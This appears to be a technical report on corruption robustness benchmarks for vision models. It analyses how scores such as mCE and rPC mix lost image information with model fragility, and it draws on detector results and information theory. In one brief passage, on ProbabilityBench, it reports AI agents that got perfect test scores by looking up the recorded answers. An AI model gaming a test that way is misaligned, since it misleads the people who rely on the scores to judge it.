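# Separating information loss from model fragility in corruption robustness scores

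## Corrupted test images and the two reasons a score can fall

Corruption robustness is a computer vision system's ability to keep giving correct answers when its input images get worse because of camera shake, darkness, fog, sensor noise or lossy compression such as JPEG. Researchers measure it with corruption benchmarks, which are sets of test images deliberately degraded with software. A model usually scores lower on these images than on the clean originals. Part of the drop may come from weakness in the model, which is the common interpretation, and part may come from information lost from the images. A strong enough blur, for example, removes the detail needed to answer the question, so no model or person could answer from the image except by luck. Separating the two causes requires evidence that the standard scores don't provide.

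### How a corruption benchmark is built

Most of the field follows the pattern of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They started from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs each labeled with one of a thousand categories. In this report, a corruption is a change made to a test image, such as blur, noise, fog or compression, without changing its reference answer. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs for 15 corruptions in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital), each with five preset strengths, called severity levels. One corruption at one severity level is a condition, so ImageNet-C has 75 conditions and 3.75 million test images. The programs also imitate natural variation, for example by generating a different fog cloud for each image. The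 model under test should not have been trained on these corruptions, since the aim is to measure how well it handles unfamiliar damage. An answer counts as right if it matches the label of the clean photograph.

*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) defines corruption robustness as the probability that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over the corruptions c. Here f is the model, and x and y are an image and its label from the clean data. Because c changes the image but not the label, the definition assumes that y is still the correct label for the corrupted image. This is called the label-preservation assumption. Wang and colleagues accordingly treat corruptions as a covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the mapping from images to labels stays the same. This is clearly reasonable for light rain, but if noise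 has turned a photograph into grey static, it is hard to say which single label the mapping would give.

Later benchmarks extended the recipe to other tasks. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the same 15 corruptions at five levels to three detection datasets, where a model has to draw a box around each object and name it. It kept the original boxes as the answers. Vision-language models, which take an image together with a question in words, are now tested the same way. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) ran 133 corrupted settings per model and dataset with the questions and answer formats fixed. This report uses "item" for whatever is scored, which can be an image with its label, an object with its box, a pixel region, or an image with a question.

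Researchers usually justify changing only the pixels by saying that this isolates the cause of a changed answer. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, which uses 849 questions under 19 corruptions at five levels. They are right that if only the image changes, the damage to it must have caused any new answer. But this doesn't show whether the model mishandled evidence that was still in the image or the corruption had removed that evidence.

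The assumption is still standard. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes synthetic corruptions of video as preserving the underlying content. Its questions for the synthetic half came from frames of the source video before corruption, and the questions, options and reference answers are identical for a clean clip and its corrupted copy. The other half of the benchmark uses driving footage from real rain, snow, fog and night. For that half, annotators inspected the degraded footage itself when they prepared the questions and discarded clips they judged unsuitable, so they had a chance to notice when an answer was not visible.

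Some papers question whether corruptions preserve labels, mostly in passing. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their corruptions as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing", and remark that fog often obscures an object's class more than a change of brightness does. They divide each model's errors by those of a baseline model, which adjusts for difficulty but does not identify its source. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), a study of how well vision-language models express uncertainty, leaves out motion blur and zoom blur because they may change the meaning of a picture. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses the familiar corruption families to produce ambiguous examples on which classifiers disagree, but fog of a given strength cannot both reliably create ambiguity and leave every label intact.

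### Two errors that count the same

A detector may return no box for a parked car in a street scene with light synthetic snow, even though anyone who glances at the image can see the car. Michaelis and colleagues documented failures of this kind in Faster R-CNN, a leading detector at the time, which missed objects "still clearly visible to a human eye" once they added snow.

A road sign at the far end of the same street is a dozen pixels wide and heavily blurred. Nobody can read it, because the blur has mixed the letters together and the limited precision of the image file has rounded away whatever trace remained. A model that has to transcribe the sign gets it wrong, and the score gives this error the same weight as the wrong answer on the car.

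The missed car is an example of model fragility, which is the part of a score's drop that a better observer would avoid given the same pixels. The rest of the drop is information loss, as with the sign, and no observer could avoid it because the corrupted image no longer determines the answer.

Some corruptions lower scores almost entirely for one of the two reasons. Saxena and colleagues tried colour inversion, which swaps every pixel value for its opposite. Inverting a second time restores the original exactly, so no information is lost, yet average accuracy on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, fell by 10.1 percentage points. Except for the occasional picture in which nobody could spot the inversion, that fall is due to fragility. At the other extreme, *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (Hao and Floresca, 2026) degrades medical images in fourteen steps, the last of which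 is a completely black picture. Any correct answers at that step come from the wording of the question, the frequency of the answers or luck.

Most conditions lie somewhere between these, and how bad an image looks is a poor guide to where a condition falls. Saxena and colleagues found that, on average, severe darkening lowered MMBench scores by 1.6 points, while the mildest setting of glass blur, which shuffles detail as frosted glass does, lowered them by 8.1. They offer this as evidence against the suspicion that models fail merely because the images are ruined. The evidence is good for mild glass blur, but it does not settle why scores fall at the strongest settings, where the images may also have lost the information needed to answer.

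Measuring how much each reason contributes to a fall in score requires knowing the best possible accuracy on the corrupted images. This is the accuracy of an observer who knows the true probability of each answer given the corrupted image and always picks the most likely one. Depending on its value, the same fall can support nearly opposite conclusions about a model. Suppose a model scores 90% on clean images and 60% on corrupted ones. If the best possible accuracy on the corrupted images is 70%, then 20 of the 30 lost points were unavoidable and 10 were the model's own failure. If it is 88%, then 2 were unavoidable and 28 were the model's own failure.

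The best possible accuracy rarely drops to zero, even when the image is useless. If "yes" is the right answer to 70% of the yes-or-no questions in a test, an observer who sees only black images can score 70% by always answering "yes". In tests by Saxena and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, answered 88.4% of the MMBench questions correctly with the images and still answered about 40% correctly without them.

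Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so researchers often use human performance as a reference instead. The human ceiling is the accuracy that people reach on the same corrupted items under a stated viewing procedure. The procedure must be stated because it affects accuracy. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed participants each image for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose one of 16 categories; a longer look might well have raised their accuracy. Models can exceed the human ceiling, as three of the study's 21 models did under very heavy Gaussian noise (random grain over the whole image). If people reliably name the object, the image still contains the information needed to identify it. Human failure is much weaker evidence that this information is gone, because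 the image may contain it in a form that people do not pick up.

For most of today's benchmarks, nobody knows how much each cause contributes, though there are hints. The 2019 results concern classifiers that are now outdated, and *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes newer vision-language models as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their very large training sets already contain such images. But scores still fall on the synthetic videos, where He and colleagues report losses of 7.8 to 11.4 points across 23 open-weight models. That range is narrow for models with 0.8 to 125 billion parameters. The accuracy table is consistent with much of the loss being common to every observer because the evidence is gone, but also with similarly trained models sharing the same weaknesses.

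Human data show that total information loss is the exception. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed human answers to distorted photographs of objects and found accuracy significantly above guessing in 54 of 65 conditions. In the other 11, the distortion may have removed nearly all the information, but this is uncertain because each condition had only four participants.

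### Answerability belongs to the question

An item is answerable if its reference answer can still be worked out from the corrupted image, as judged by a stated test, such as whether most of a panel of viewers get it right or whether some model does. Answerability depends on the task as well as the image. A blurred photograph may still clearly show a car in the road but not its number plate, so the same file is answerable for a detector and unanswerable for a plate reader. No severity level can therefore mark the point at which an image stops being usable without reference to a task.

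*CLEAR* (2026), which describes a model that can restore a damaged picture before it answers, gives two similar examples. In a noisy photograph, the model counts three people without any restoration. In another photograph, with strong motion blur, it judges the lettering on a sign unreadable, runs the restoration step and then reads "NO PARKING". The second example shows why an answer should not be called lost too early. Restoration uses only the same pixels and what the model learned in training about how signs look, so either the letters were still recoverable or the model filled in a common sign and was lucky. The paper also reports that restoration can fail when the crucial evidence is tiny and badly damaged, even though the picture as a whole improves.

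Corruption erases small objects before large ones, which affects comparisons between datasets. Under the same corruptions, Faster R-CNN kept about 60% of its clean score on Pascal VOC, a set of fairly simple photographs, and 33% on Cityscapes, whose street scenes contain many small objects. The two datasets use different scoring rules (Pascal's is more lenient about where the box sits), so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Even with identical rules, the gap could arise because the detector is worse at small objects under corruption, or because a pedestrian twenty pixels high disappears in fog that leaves a bus recognisable.

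### Who needs the difference

Someone choosing between models wants to know which will do better on images that are still usable. Suppose half the test items are unanswerable. One model gets 90% of the answerable items right and its rival gets 80%, while both score 10% on the rest. Their overall scores are 50% and 45%, so the ten-point gap on answerable items shrinks to five. If the rival is also better at guessing the more common answer when the image is unusable, the gap can close or reverse. Hendrycks and Dietterich presented ImageNet-C as a way to show which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications, which requires ranking the models correctly. Using synthetic rather than natural corruptions can also change the ranking. He and colleagues found that MiniCPM-V 4.5 beat Cosmos-Reason2 under all four synthetic driving corruptions but lost to it under all four natural counterparts.

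The reason a score fell determines what someone trying to improve the model should work on. Different training images or a different image encoder may fix a fall caused by colour inversion or mild glass blur. They can't fix a fall caused by lost evidence, and further training on those items may mostly teach the model to guess from habit. A test set can easily include such items by accident. Sui and colleagues built theirs from questions on which three small models changed their answers as the severity rose, in order to leave out items that reveal nothing about robustness. This rule admits questions where the models were brittle, but also questions where the relevant detail faded between one severity level and the next.

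The distinction matters more when writing a safety requirement, because the right behaviour differs between the two cases. The system should detect the pedestrian if they are visible, but if nothing is visible it should decline to answer, slow down or hand over to a person. Requiring a fixed accuracy in both cases rewards confident guessing. Hao and Floresca argue that a medical model should recognise insufficient evidence and abstain. In their tests, at the severity where its reliability broke down, MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, still gave definite answers in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of damage. They add that this breaking point describes the model's behaviour and does not show that the visual evidence has disappeared, so some of those answers may have been well founded. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that models have particular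 difficulty abstaining when part of the image is masked but the question still seems sensible, because what remains of the image prompts them to answer.

Corrections to the plain score fall into three families. The first estimates the best any observer could do from the corrupted pixels and penalizes the model only for falling short of that level. The second compares the model's accuracy with human accuracy on the same corrupted images, as Shen and colleagues do over the whole range from no visible damage to complete distortion. The third gives little or no weight to items that nobody could answer, as judged by a test such as whether human viewers do better than chance.

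## What mean and relative corruption scores compute

Most corruption benchmarks still report one of four scores that two papers introduced in 2019. Mean corruption error (mCE) and relative mCE compare a classifier's errors with those of a baseline model. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) averages a detector's score over all conditions, and relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides that average by the clean score. These formulas use only test scores from the model and sometimes the baseline, so they measure how far a score fell but not how much of the fall was avoidable.

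### The four formulas

Corruptions differ in difficulty, so a plain average of errors is hard to interpret. AlexNet, a network from 2012, mislabelled 56.5% of images under changed brightness and 92.3% under impulse noise, which scatters wrongly coloured pixels over the picture. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich put the corruptions on a common scale by dividing a model's error on each one by AlexNet's. The corruption error for a corruption c is

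CE(c) = E(c) / A(c)

where E(c) is the model's error rate under c, averaged over the five severity levels, and A(c) is AlexNet's. mCE is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, scores 76.7.

A model's mCE also improves if the model simply gets better at recognising objects in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a second score that would isolate the decline under corruption, so they subtracted the clean error from both sides of the division:

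Relative CE(c) = [E(c) − E(clean)] / [A(c) − A(clean)]

Relative mCE averages the relative corruption error over the 15 corruptions. ResNet-50 scores 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet-50, and that better accuracy explained most of the progress in mCE.

The usual score for detectors is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or draws false boxes. Michaelis and colleagues averaged it over all 75 conditions and compared the result with the clean score:

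mPC = average of P(c, s) over all corruptions c and severity levels s

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

P is the AP computed under the dataset's rules. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mPC. They also report the clean score and rPC to distinguish general improvements in detection from improvements in handling corrupted images.

### Where lost information enters

Write B(c) for the best possible accuracy under corruption c. A model's error is then the unavoidable part, 1 − B(c), plus the model's own shortfall, g(c). Putting both into the formula for corruption error gives

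CE(c) = [1 − B(c) + g(c)] / [1 − B(c) + g_AlexNet(c)]

The unavoidable error appears in both the numerator and denominator of mCE, and it doesn't cancel. Relative mCE subtracts the clean error, but this doesn't remove the unavoidable error, because errors from lost evidence arise only once the image is corrupted. mPC is the average of B − g over the conditions, and rPC divides that average by the clean score. B and g appear only as a difference, so neither can be recovered from the published score.

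The model in the earlier example scores 90% on clean images and 60% on corrupted ones, so its rPC is 67%, whether the best possible accuracy on the corrupted images is 70% or 88%. If a baseline model misclassifies 40% of the clean images and 80% of the corrupted ones, the first model's corruption error is 50% and its relative corruption error is 75%, again for either best possible accuracy.

Subtracting one model's error from another's on the same images removes the unavoidable part and leaves the difference between their shortfalls, so some comparisons between models are informative even without knowing B. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) but has a lower mCE (73.4 against 76.7). Both networks were tested on the same corrupted files, so lost evidence can't explain why ResNet-50 did worse. Some of its errors were avoidable, but the comparison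 gives only a minimum for how many, since DenseNet-121 may also be far from the best possible.

### When nothing is left to see

The scores are easiest to analyse when a condition destroys all the evidence. Every model must then guess, and the best it can do is the guessing rate, which is the frequency of the most common answer.

In a multiple-choice test with four equally common answers, that rate is 25%. A model with a clean score of 90% then keeps 25/90, or 28%, of it, while a model with a clean score of 70% keeps 36%. The second model gets the better rPC on this condition, although neither gets any usable information from the images. In the extreme case, a model that gives the same answer for every image has an rPC of 100%, because corruption never changes its score.

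This effect is negligible for ImageNet, where random guessing among a thousand categories is right about 0.1% of the time. The same problem in relative mCE is large enough to matter on ImageNet. If a corruption erased all the information in the images, ResNet-50's error would rise by 76.0 points, from 23.9% to 99.9%, and AlexNet's by 56.4 points, from 43.5%. ResNet-50 would get a relative corruption error of 135 against AlexNet's 100, only because it classified more of the clean images correctly.

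mCE behaves differently. Both networks would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so the ratio would be 1 and the condition would tell us nothing about either. It would still affect the final figure. Suppose a model's error rates at the five severity levels are 20%, 30%, 40%, 100% and 100%, and the baseline's are 50%, 65%, 80%, 100% and 100%. The model makes fewer than half as many errors as the baseline at the three usable levels (a ratio of 0.46), but over all five levels the ratio is 0.73.

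Detectors can hardly guess, since nothing in a blank image shows where the boxes belong. Their AP should be close to zero on any condition that destroys the image, which caps rPC. If 25 of the 75 conditions left no object visible, a detector that kept its full clean AP on the other 50 would still score only 67%.

In real benchmarks, the same severity level may make one photograph unreadable but not another. The distortions above are then proportional to the share of unreadable photographs, which the scores don't measure.

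### A constant loss makes rPC rise

Even when corruption leaves much of the evidence intact, a detector can have a higher rPC just because its clean score is higher, which is easy to mistake for robustness. If corruption lowers every detector's score by the same d points, then rPC = 1 − d/P(clean), which rises with the clean score. With a loss of 18 points, a detector that starts at 36 keeps 50% of its score and one that starts at 50 keeps 64%.

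The 2019 detection results follow this pattern closely. Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN with four backbones (the part of the network that turns the image into features), along with detectors that differ in the later part, the head, which proposes and names the boxes. These are some of their results on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, with the points lost worked out from the two scores:

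| Detector and backbone | Clean AP | mPC | Points lost | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 54.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 (32x4d) | 40.1 | 22.3 | 17.8 | 55.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 (64x4d) | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6% |
| Cascade R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 49.7% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade, ResNeXt-101 (64x4d) | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 64.7% |

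Across the four Faster R-CNN backbones, the loss barely changes, while rPC rises by more than six percentage points. A constant loss of 18.1 points would by itself have raised rPC from 50% to 56%. Hybrid Task Cascade, which had the highest rPC at the time, lost 17.9 points, about as much as the others. Michaelis and colleagues noticed this pattern and described every corruption except the blurs as reducing performance by a fixed amount, whatever the backbone.

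At least three readings fit these figures. The corruptions may have erased evidence that every detector relied on, or the detectors may share a weakness. Both of these readings also fit the similar losses of the video models. Michaelis and colleagues favoured a third, that a stronger backbone makes a detector more robust and a better head does not. The rise in rPC is poor evidence for this, because the division would produce it anyway. A comparison in the table is better evidence. Cascade R-CNN and the third Faster R-CNN have nearly the same clean score, but the Faster R-CNN, which has the stronger backbone, scores 2.2 points higher on the same corrupted images, so that much of Cascade R-CNN's loss was avoidable. Finding out how much more was avoidable would require knowing which objects were still visible in the corrupted images, and an average over all the original boxes doesn't contain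 that information.

A training experiment in the same paper gives a larger minimum for the loss caused by model fragility. Michaelis and colleagues added copies of the training images with the textures of random paintings, so that the detector would rely less on texture. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, this left Faster R-CNN's clean AP almost unchanged (36.3 instead of 36.4) and raised mPC from 12.2 to 17.2. So at least 5.0 of the 24.2 points that the ordinary detector lost came from model fragility. The remaining 19.2 could come from fragility or from information loss.

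Training only on the repainted images lowered the COCO detector's score from 36.3 to 21.5 on clean photographs and from 18.2 to 14.1 on corrupted ones. Its rPC nevertheless rose from 50.2% to 65.6%, so choosing between the two detectors by rPC would favor the one that performs worse on both clean and corrupted images.

Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone kept 60.4% of its clean score on Pascal VOC and 33.4% on Cityscapes. This gap is just as ambiguous, and Pascal's more lenient rule for box positions makes it harder to interpret. Comparing Cityscapes with COCO, where the detector kept 50.2%, is cleaner because COCO and Cityscapes share a rule and the clean scores are almost identical (36.3 and 36.4). Neither the rule nor dividing by the clean score can explain that gap. The small objects in Cityscapes are a plausible cause, either because the corruption erased them or because the detector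 missed them.

rPC and relative mCE can also disagree about the same models. The rounded figures in Hendrycks and Dietterich imply that AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% to about 21%, a loss of about 35 points, and ResNet-50's falls from 76.1% to about 39%, a loss of about 37 points. By rPC, AlexNet keeps 37% of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 keeps 51%, which looks like a large gain in robustness, but relative mCE puts ResNet-50 slightly behind. I don't think the data favour either description, since both follow from a nearly constant loss and differ only in what they compare it with.

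Whether a relative score uses accuracy or error can also change which model looks more robust. If two models with clean accuracies of 90% and 80% each lose 20 points, the first keeps a larger share of its accuracy (78% against 75%), but its errors triple while the second model's only double. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, using sensor readings instead of images. It defines rPC as the error with a faulty sensor divided by the clean error, so lower is better. Of the nine models tested on heart rate estimation, ModernTCN had the lowest average error under faults, at 5.3 beats per minute, but the worst rPC, at 2.19. PatchTSMixer had about twice the error, at 10.3 beats per minute, but the best rPC, at 1.10, because it was already inaccurate with working sensors.

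### What the baseline model corrects

Dividing by AlexNet's error changes how much each corruption counts toward the average. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) points out that a shared baseline only rescales each corruption by a constant, so it can't change the order of models on any single corruption. But the order can change when the scores are averaged across corruptions. Suppose one model gets 30% of images wrong under changed brightness and 80% under impulse noise, and another gets 40% and 69% wrong. The second has the lower average error, 54.5% against 55%. After dividing each error by AlexNet's, the first has the lower average, 70% against 73%.

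Dividing by AlexNet's error usefully reduces the weight of errors on corruptions that ruin many images, because those corruptions also raise AlexNet's error. But the reduction is small, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. An error on a corruption that left nothing visible would still have 57% of the weight of an error on the brightness corruption.

A high AlexNet error may reflect AlexNet's own weakness. ResNet-50's error under impulse noise is about 77%, so at least 15 points of AlexNet's 92.3% were avoidable. Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for how hard a corruption was for one weak network, which mixes information lost to the corruption with that network's particular failings. These failings have more influence on relative mCE. AlexNet lost only 17 points under JPEG compression, against 49 under impulse noise, so each point another network loses to JPEG counts almost three times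 as much. SqueezeNet, a small network with roughly AlexNet's clean accuracy, gets a relative corruption error of 229 for JPEG and 114 for impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that "any baseline will do", which is true if the aim is to put the corruptions on similar scales. Using human errors as the baseline would bring the divisor closer to a measure of what people can still see.

An outside baseline has one clear advantage over dividing by the model's own clean score. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) notes that if an update raises a model's clean and corrupted errors in the same proportion, a score relative to the model's own clean error may not show the change, but a score relative to a fixed baseline can.

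### The scores in current use

These formulas remain common in work from 2025 and 2026. For detectors, mPC is often the main robustness figure. *GIFT* (2026) reports it on Cityscapes-C with a modern backbone, DINOv2-Large, averaging over every corruption type and severity level. It uses the lenient rule for box positions, so its values aren't comparable with the 2019 value of 12.2. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) improves mPC on the same benchmark by 6.3 points over a Faster R-CNN that already has a DINOv2 backbone, so the corrupted images still contained the information needed to gain at least those 6.3 points.

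*WiSE-OD* (2025) reports an even clearer case with infrared images. A detector with all its weights adjusted to infrared scored 93.6 on clean images and 56.4 under corruption. Adjusting only a small part of the network gave 91.8 and 71.0. At least 14.6 points of the first detector's drop under corruption were therefore avoidable.

Papers on classifiers still report mCE, but with different baselines. *RECAP* (2026), on handwritten digits, still uses AlexNet. *From Code to Field* (2025), on mango leaf diseases, uses ResNet-101, and *uTHCD-C* (2026), on handwritten Tamil characters, uses VGG16-BN. An mCE of 75 therefore means something different in each paper. Comparisons within one paper can still be informative. On the Tamil characters, MnasNet recognises over 97% of the clean images, but when both networks are tested on the same corrupted images, it makes far more errors than ConvNeXt (an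 mCE of 1.85 against 0.75, where the baseline is 1).

Saxena and colleagues compute mCE for vision-language models, using the model with the lowest clean accuracy as the baseline. Their mCE values add little information to the clean scores. Qwen3-VL-30B has an mCE of 62.9 on MMBench, and its clean error is 63% of the baseline's. For all nine models, on both of the paper's question sets, this ratio of clean errors is within about seven points of the mCE. Many of the 133 corruption settings barely affect these models, so the average mostly reflects mistakes they already make on clean images.

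The same paper has a second score that addresses the guessing problem. It divides the accuracy points lost to corruption by the model's visual gain, which is its clean accuracy minus its accuracy without any image. At 100%, the model does no better with the corrupted image than with no image. Qwen3-VL-4B scored above 100% in two settings on MMMU-Pro, a set of harder, university-style questions. Lost information can't explain the excess, because the model would have done better by ignoring the image. This evidence is weak, since the model's whole visual gain on MMMU-Pro is 7.1 points, or about 38 questions. A score of exactly 100% would still be ambiguous, because the information needed to answer could be gone or the model could be unable to use it.

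None of these scores includes a check that the correct answer can still be recovered from the corrupted image. The closest recent work, *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), measures how strong each corruption is by comparing corrupted COCO photographs with the originals on three standard image-quality metrics. It reports that a nominal level 3 can be barely measurable in one set of corruption programs and severe in another. Elastic transform, which stretches small regions of the image, distorts more at level 2 than at level 5 on all three metrics. It also moves objects without moving their reference boxes, so part of the drop in score comes from boxes that no longer match the image.

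Becker and colleagues caution that their measures describe the strength of a distortion and don't measure the difficulty of the task. The 2019 detection results support that caution. Michaelis and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN tended to do somewhat better on the corruptions that changed pixel values most (a correlation of 0.45), because fog and brightness alter the whole image but leave local structure intact.

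Some benchmarks have moved away from averages, but this doesn't necessarily help separate information loss from model fragility. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) covers 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors, and its main score is each model's worst result across all corruptions at a given severity level. That score is sensible for a safety assessment, but the worst result is also the one most likely to come from a corruption that removed the evidence, in which case differences between models may be mostly noise.

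Brandt and colleagues also look for the worst case, but they compare it with a baseline that always predicts the average of the training data. They record the lowest severity at which any single sensor fault makes a model no better than this baseline. Every model they tested did worse than the baseline in at least one setting. This result identifies fragility, because a better model could have ignored the sensors and matched the baseline. When a model only equals the baseline, the cause could be either fragility or information loss.

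## How much of the answer survives in the pixels

Nobody can calculate the best possible accuracy on corrupted photographs, but researchers can set a lower bound on it by measuring an observer's accuracy.

### The best possible accuracy

An observer who reaches the best possible accuracy knows how common every kind of photograph is and exactly how the corruption program works, and can therefore work out the probability of each possible answer y from a corrupted image x′. The chance of being right on that image is the largest of these probabilities, and the best possible accuracy is its average:

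B = average over corrupted images x′ of [ max over y of P(y | x′) ]

Statisticians call 1 − B the Bayes error.

Suppose there are 16 equally common classes, and a corruption wipes 40% of the images and leaves the rest perfectly readable. The most likely class has probability 1 for a readable image and 1/16 for a wiped one, so the best possible accuracy is B = 0.6 + 0.4/16 = 0.625. If one class made up 30% of the images, always guessing that class on the wiped ones would raise B to 0.72, even though the corruption wiped the same number of images.

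*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition for written case reports, where B can be computed exactly because the cases are generated. A fixed rule decides each outcome from a full set of facts, but the report reveals only some of them, so cases with different outcomes can produce identical reports. For one company, the exact probability of default given its report is 12.3%, so the best answer, "no default", is wrong 12.3% of the time for any reader. Corruption can have the same effect on photographs, by leaving an image that could have come from several clean ones with different answers.

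A model can exceed B on a finite test by luck, though usually not by much. In a test of 1,000 images from the 16-class example, the best observer would guess about 25 of the 400 wiped images correctly, give or take five. Memorisation can have a larger effect, because a model that saw the test photographs and their labels during training might recognise one from a patch of colour that nobody else could use to identify the object. Dai and colleagues describe an equivalent case, in which AI agents got perfect test scores by looking up the recorded answers. The same predictions were less accurate than the best possible when scored against the true probabilities. B must therefore refer to the whole population of photographs that a test set samples, not just the files in it.

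### What processing can do to information

The mutual information between an image and its answer is the number of bits by which the image reduces uncertainty about the answer. By the data processing inequality, no computation on the image can increase this number. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) restates the inequality for machine learning. A corruption program works on the clean image without using the label, so its output can't contain more information about the answer than the clean image did. Denoising or sharpening the corrupted image afterwards can't add information about the answer either, even if it makes the image much easier to read.

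*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) applies the inequality to prediction errors. The lowest achievable error can't be lower on corrupted data than on clean data, but this doesn't show which of two corruptions does more damage. It also doesn't guarantee that severity level 5 destroys at least as much information as level 3, unless the level 5 image could be made by processing the level 3 image further.

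Fano's inequality connects the remaining uncertainty to the error rate. If H bits of uncertainty about the answer remain on average after an observer sees the image, and there are K possible answers, then every observer's error rate e satisfies

h(e) + e · log₂(K − 1) ≥ H

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). In plain terms, if the images leave a lot of doubt, every observer must often be wrong. Choosing among 16 equally likely classes takes 4 bits, and the wiping corruption leaves all 4 bits open for 40% of the images, so H = 1.6. Fano's inequality then gives an error rate of at least 21.7%. The true minimum is 37.5%, so the bound is correct but loose. It has to allow for the doubt being spread evenly over all the images, whereas here it is concentrated in the wiped ones.

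For photographs, H is as hard to find as B. A model's log loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer. Its expected value is at least H, and can be far above H if the model is poor, so using it in place of H in Fano's inequality would count the model's own flaws as lost information.

### Destroyed or only hard to use

*Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Theisen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves that the Bayes error stays the same under any invertible transformation of the input. Lowering the contrast is invertible in principle, because it multiplies each pixel's distance from mid-grey by a fixed factor, and dividing the new distance by that factor restores the picture.

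Reducing an image's contrast loses information when software rounds the result for storage. An ordinary image file has 256 levels for each colour. Cutting the contrast to a twentieth squeezes them into about 13, so roughly 20 neighbouring shades become one. People would see an almost uniform grey, and a network trained on ordinary photographs would probably fail too. Yet if the contrast were stretched again, the shading would be coarse but most large objects should be easy to recognise. Clipping is worse for the areas it affects. If a program brightens an image until a whole region reaches the maximum value, that region becomes flat white and no later adjustment can restore its detail.

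Heavy pixelation replaces each block of pixels with its average colour, so a block of vertical black and white stripes and a block of horizontal ones become the same grey square. If both directions are equally common, the best possible accuracy at telling which way the stripes run is then 50%. Pixelation loses nothing needed to tell whether the block is darker than its surroundings, because the average is preserved. Merging different images lowers the best possible accuracy only when those images have different answers, which is why rounding often has little effect on it in object recognition.

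The order in which damage occurs also matters. Take an observer who must tell two known, equally common patterns apart in random pixel noise. Theisen and colleagues give the Bayes error for this case, from which

B = Φ(d / 2σ)

where d is the distance between the patterns, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d is twice σ, B is 84%. Halving the contrast of the finished noisy picture halves both d and σ, so B doesn't change. Halving the contrast before the noise enters halves only d, and B falls to 69%. Darkening a finished photograph in software may therefore destroy much less information than real darkness, where the camera adds its noise to a weaker signal.

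Vision scientists call the perfect observer in such calculations the ideal observer, and compare people with it. Their measure, efficiency, is the signal energy the ideal observer needs to reach a given accuracy divided by the energy a person needs. Energy is proportional to the square of the contrast. Suppose a person gets 69% right on the two patterns when the ideal observer gets 84%. The ideal observer would get 69% with half the contrast, which is a quarter of the energy, so the person's efficiency is 25%. Noise accounts for the 16 points that even the ideal observer loses, and the person's own limits account for the other 15. Corruption scores need the same separation. The calculation works in the laboratory because the experimenter chose the patterns and the noise, but for photographs of dogs it would require a complete list of the ways a dog can look, which nobody has.

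### Information that a given observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues define a kind of information that depends on the observer, and they use an encrypted message as an example. In the standard theory, the message has as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text, because anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Under their definition, it has almost none for a real reader without the key.

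Their definition starts from a family V of models that the observer may use, such as all networks of a certain design. The usable information, or V-information, is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest expected log loss that any model in the family can reach with the input X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without any input. Usable information is the difference, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X), which equals ordinary mutual information if the family includes every possible function. With a restricted family, processing can increase usable information, as decryption does. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. Stretching the contrast of an image does this for a network that can't handle low contrast.

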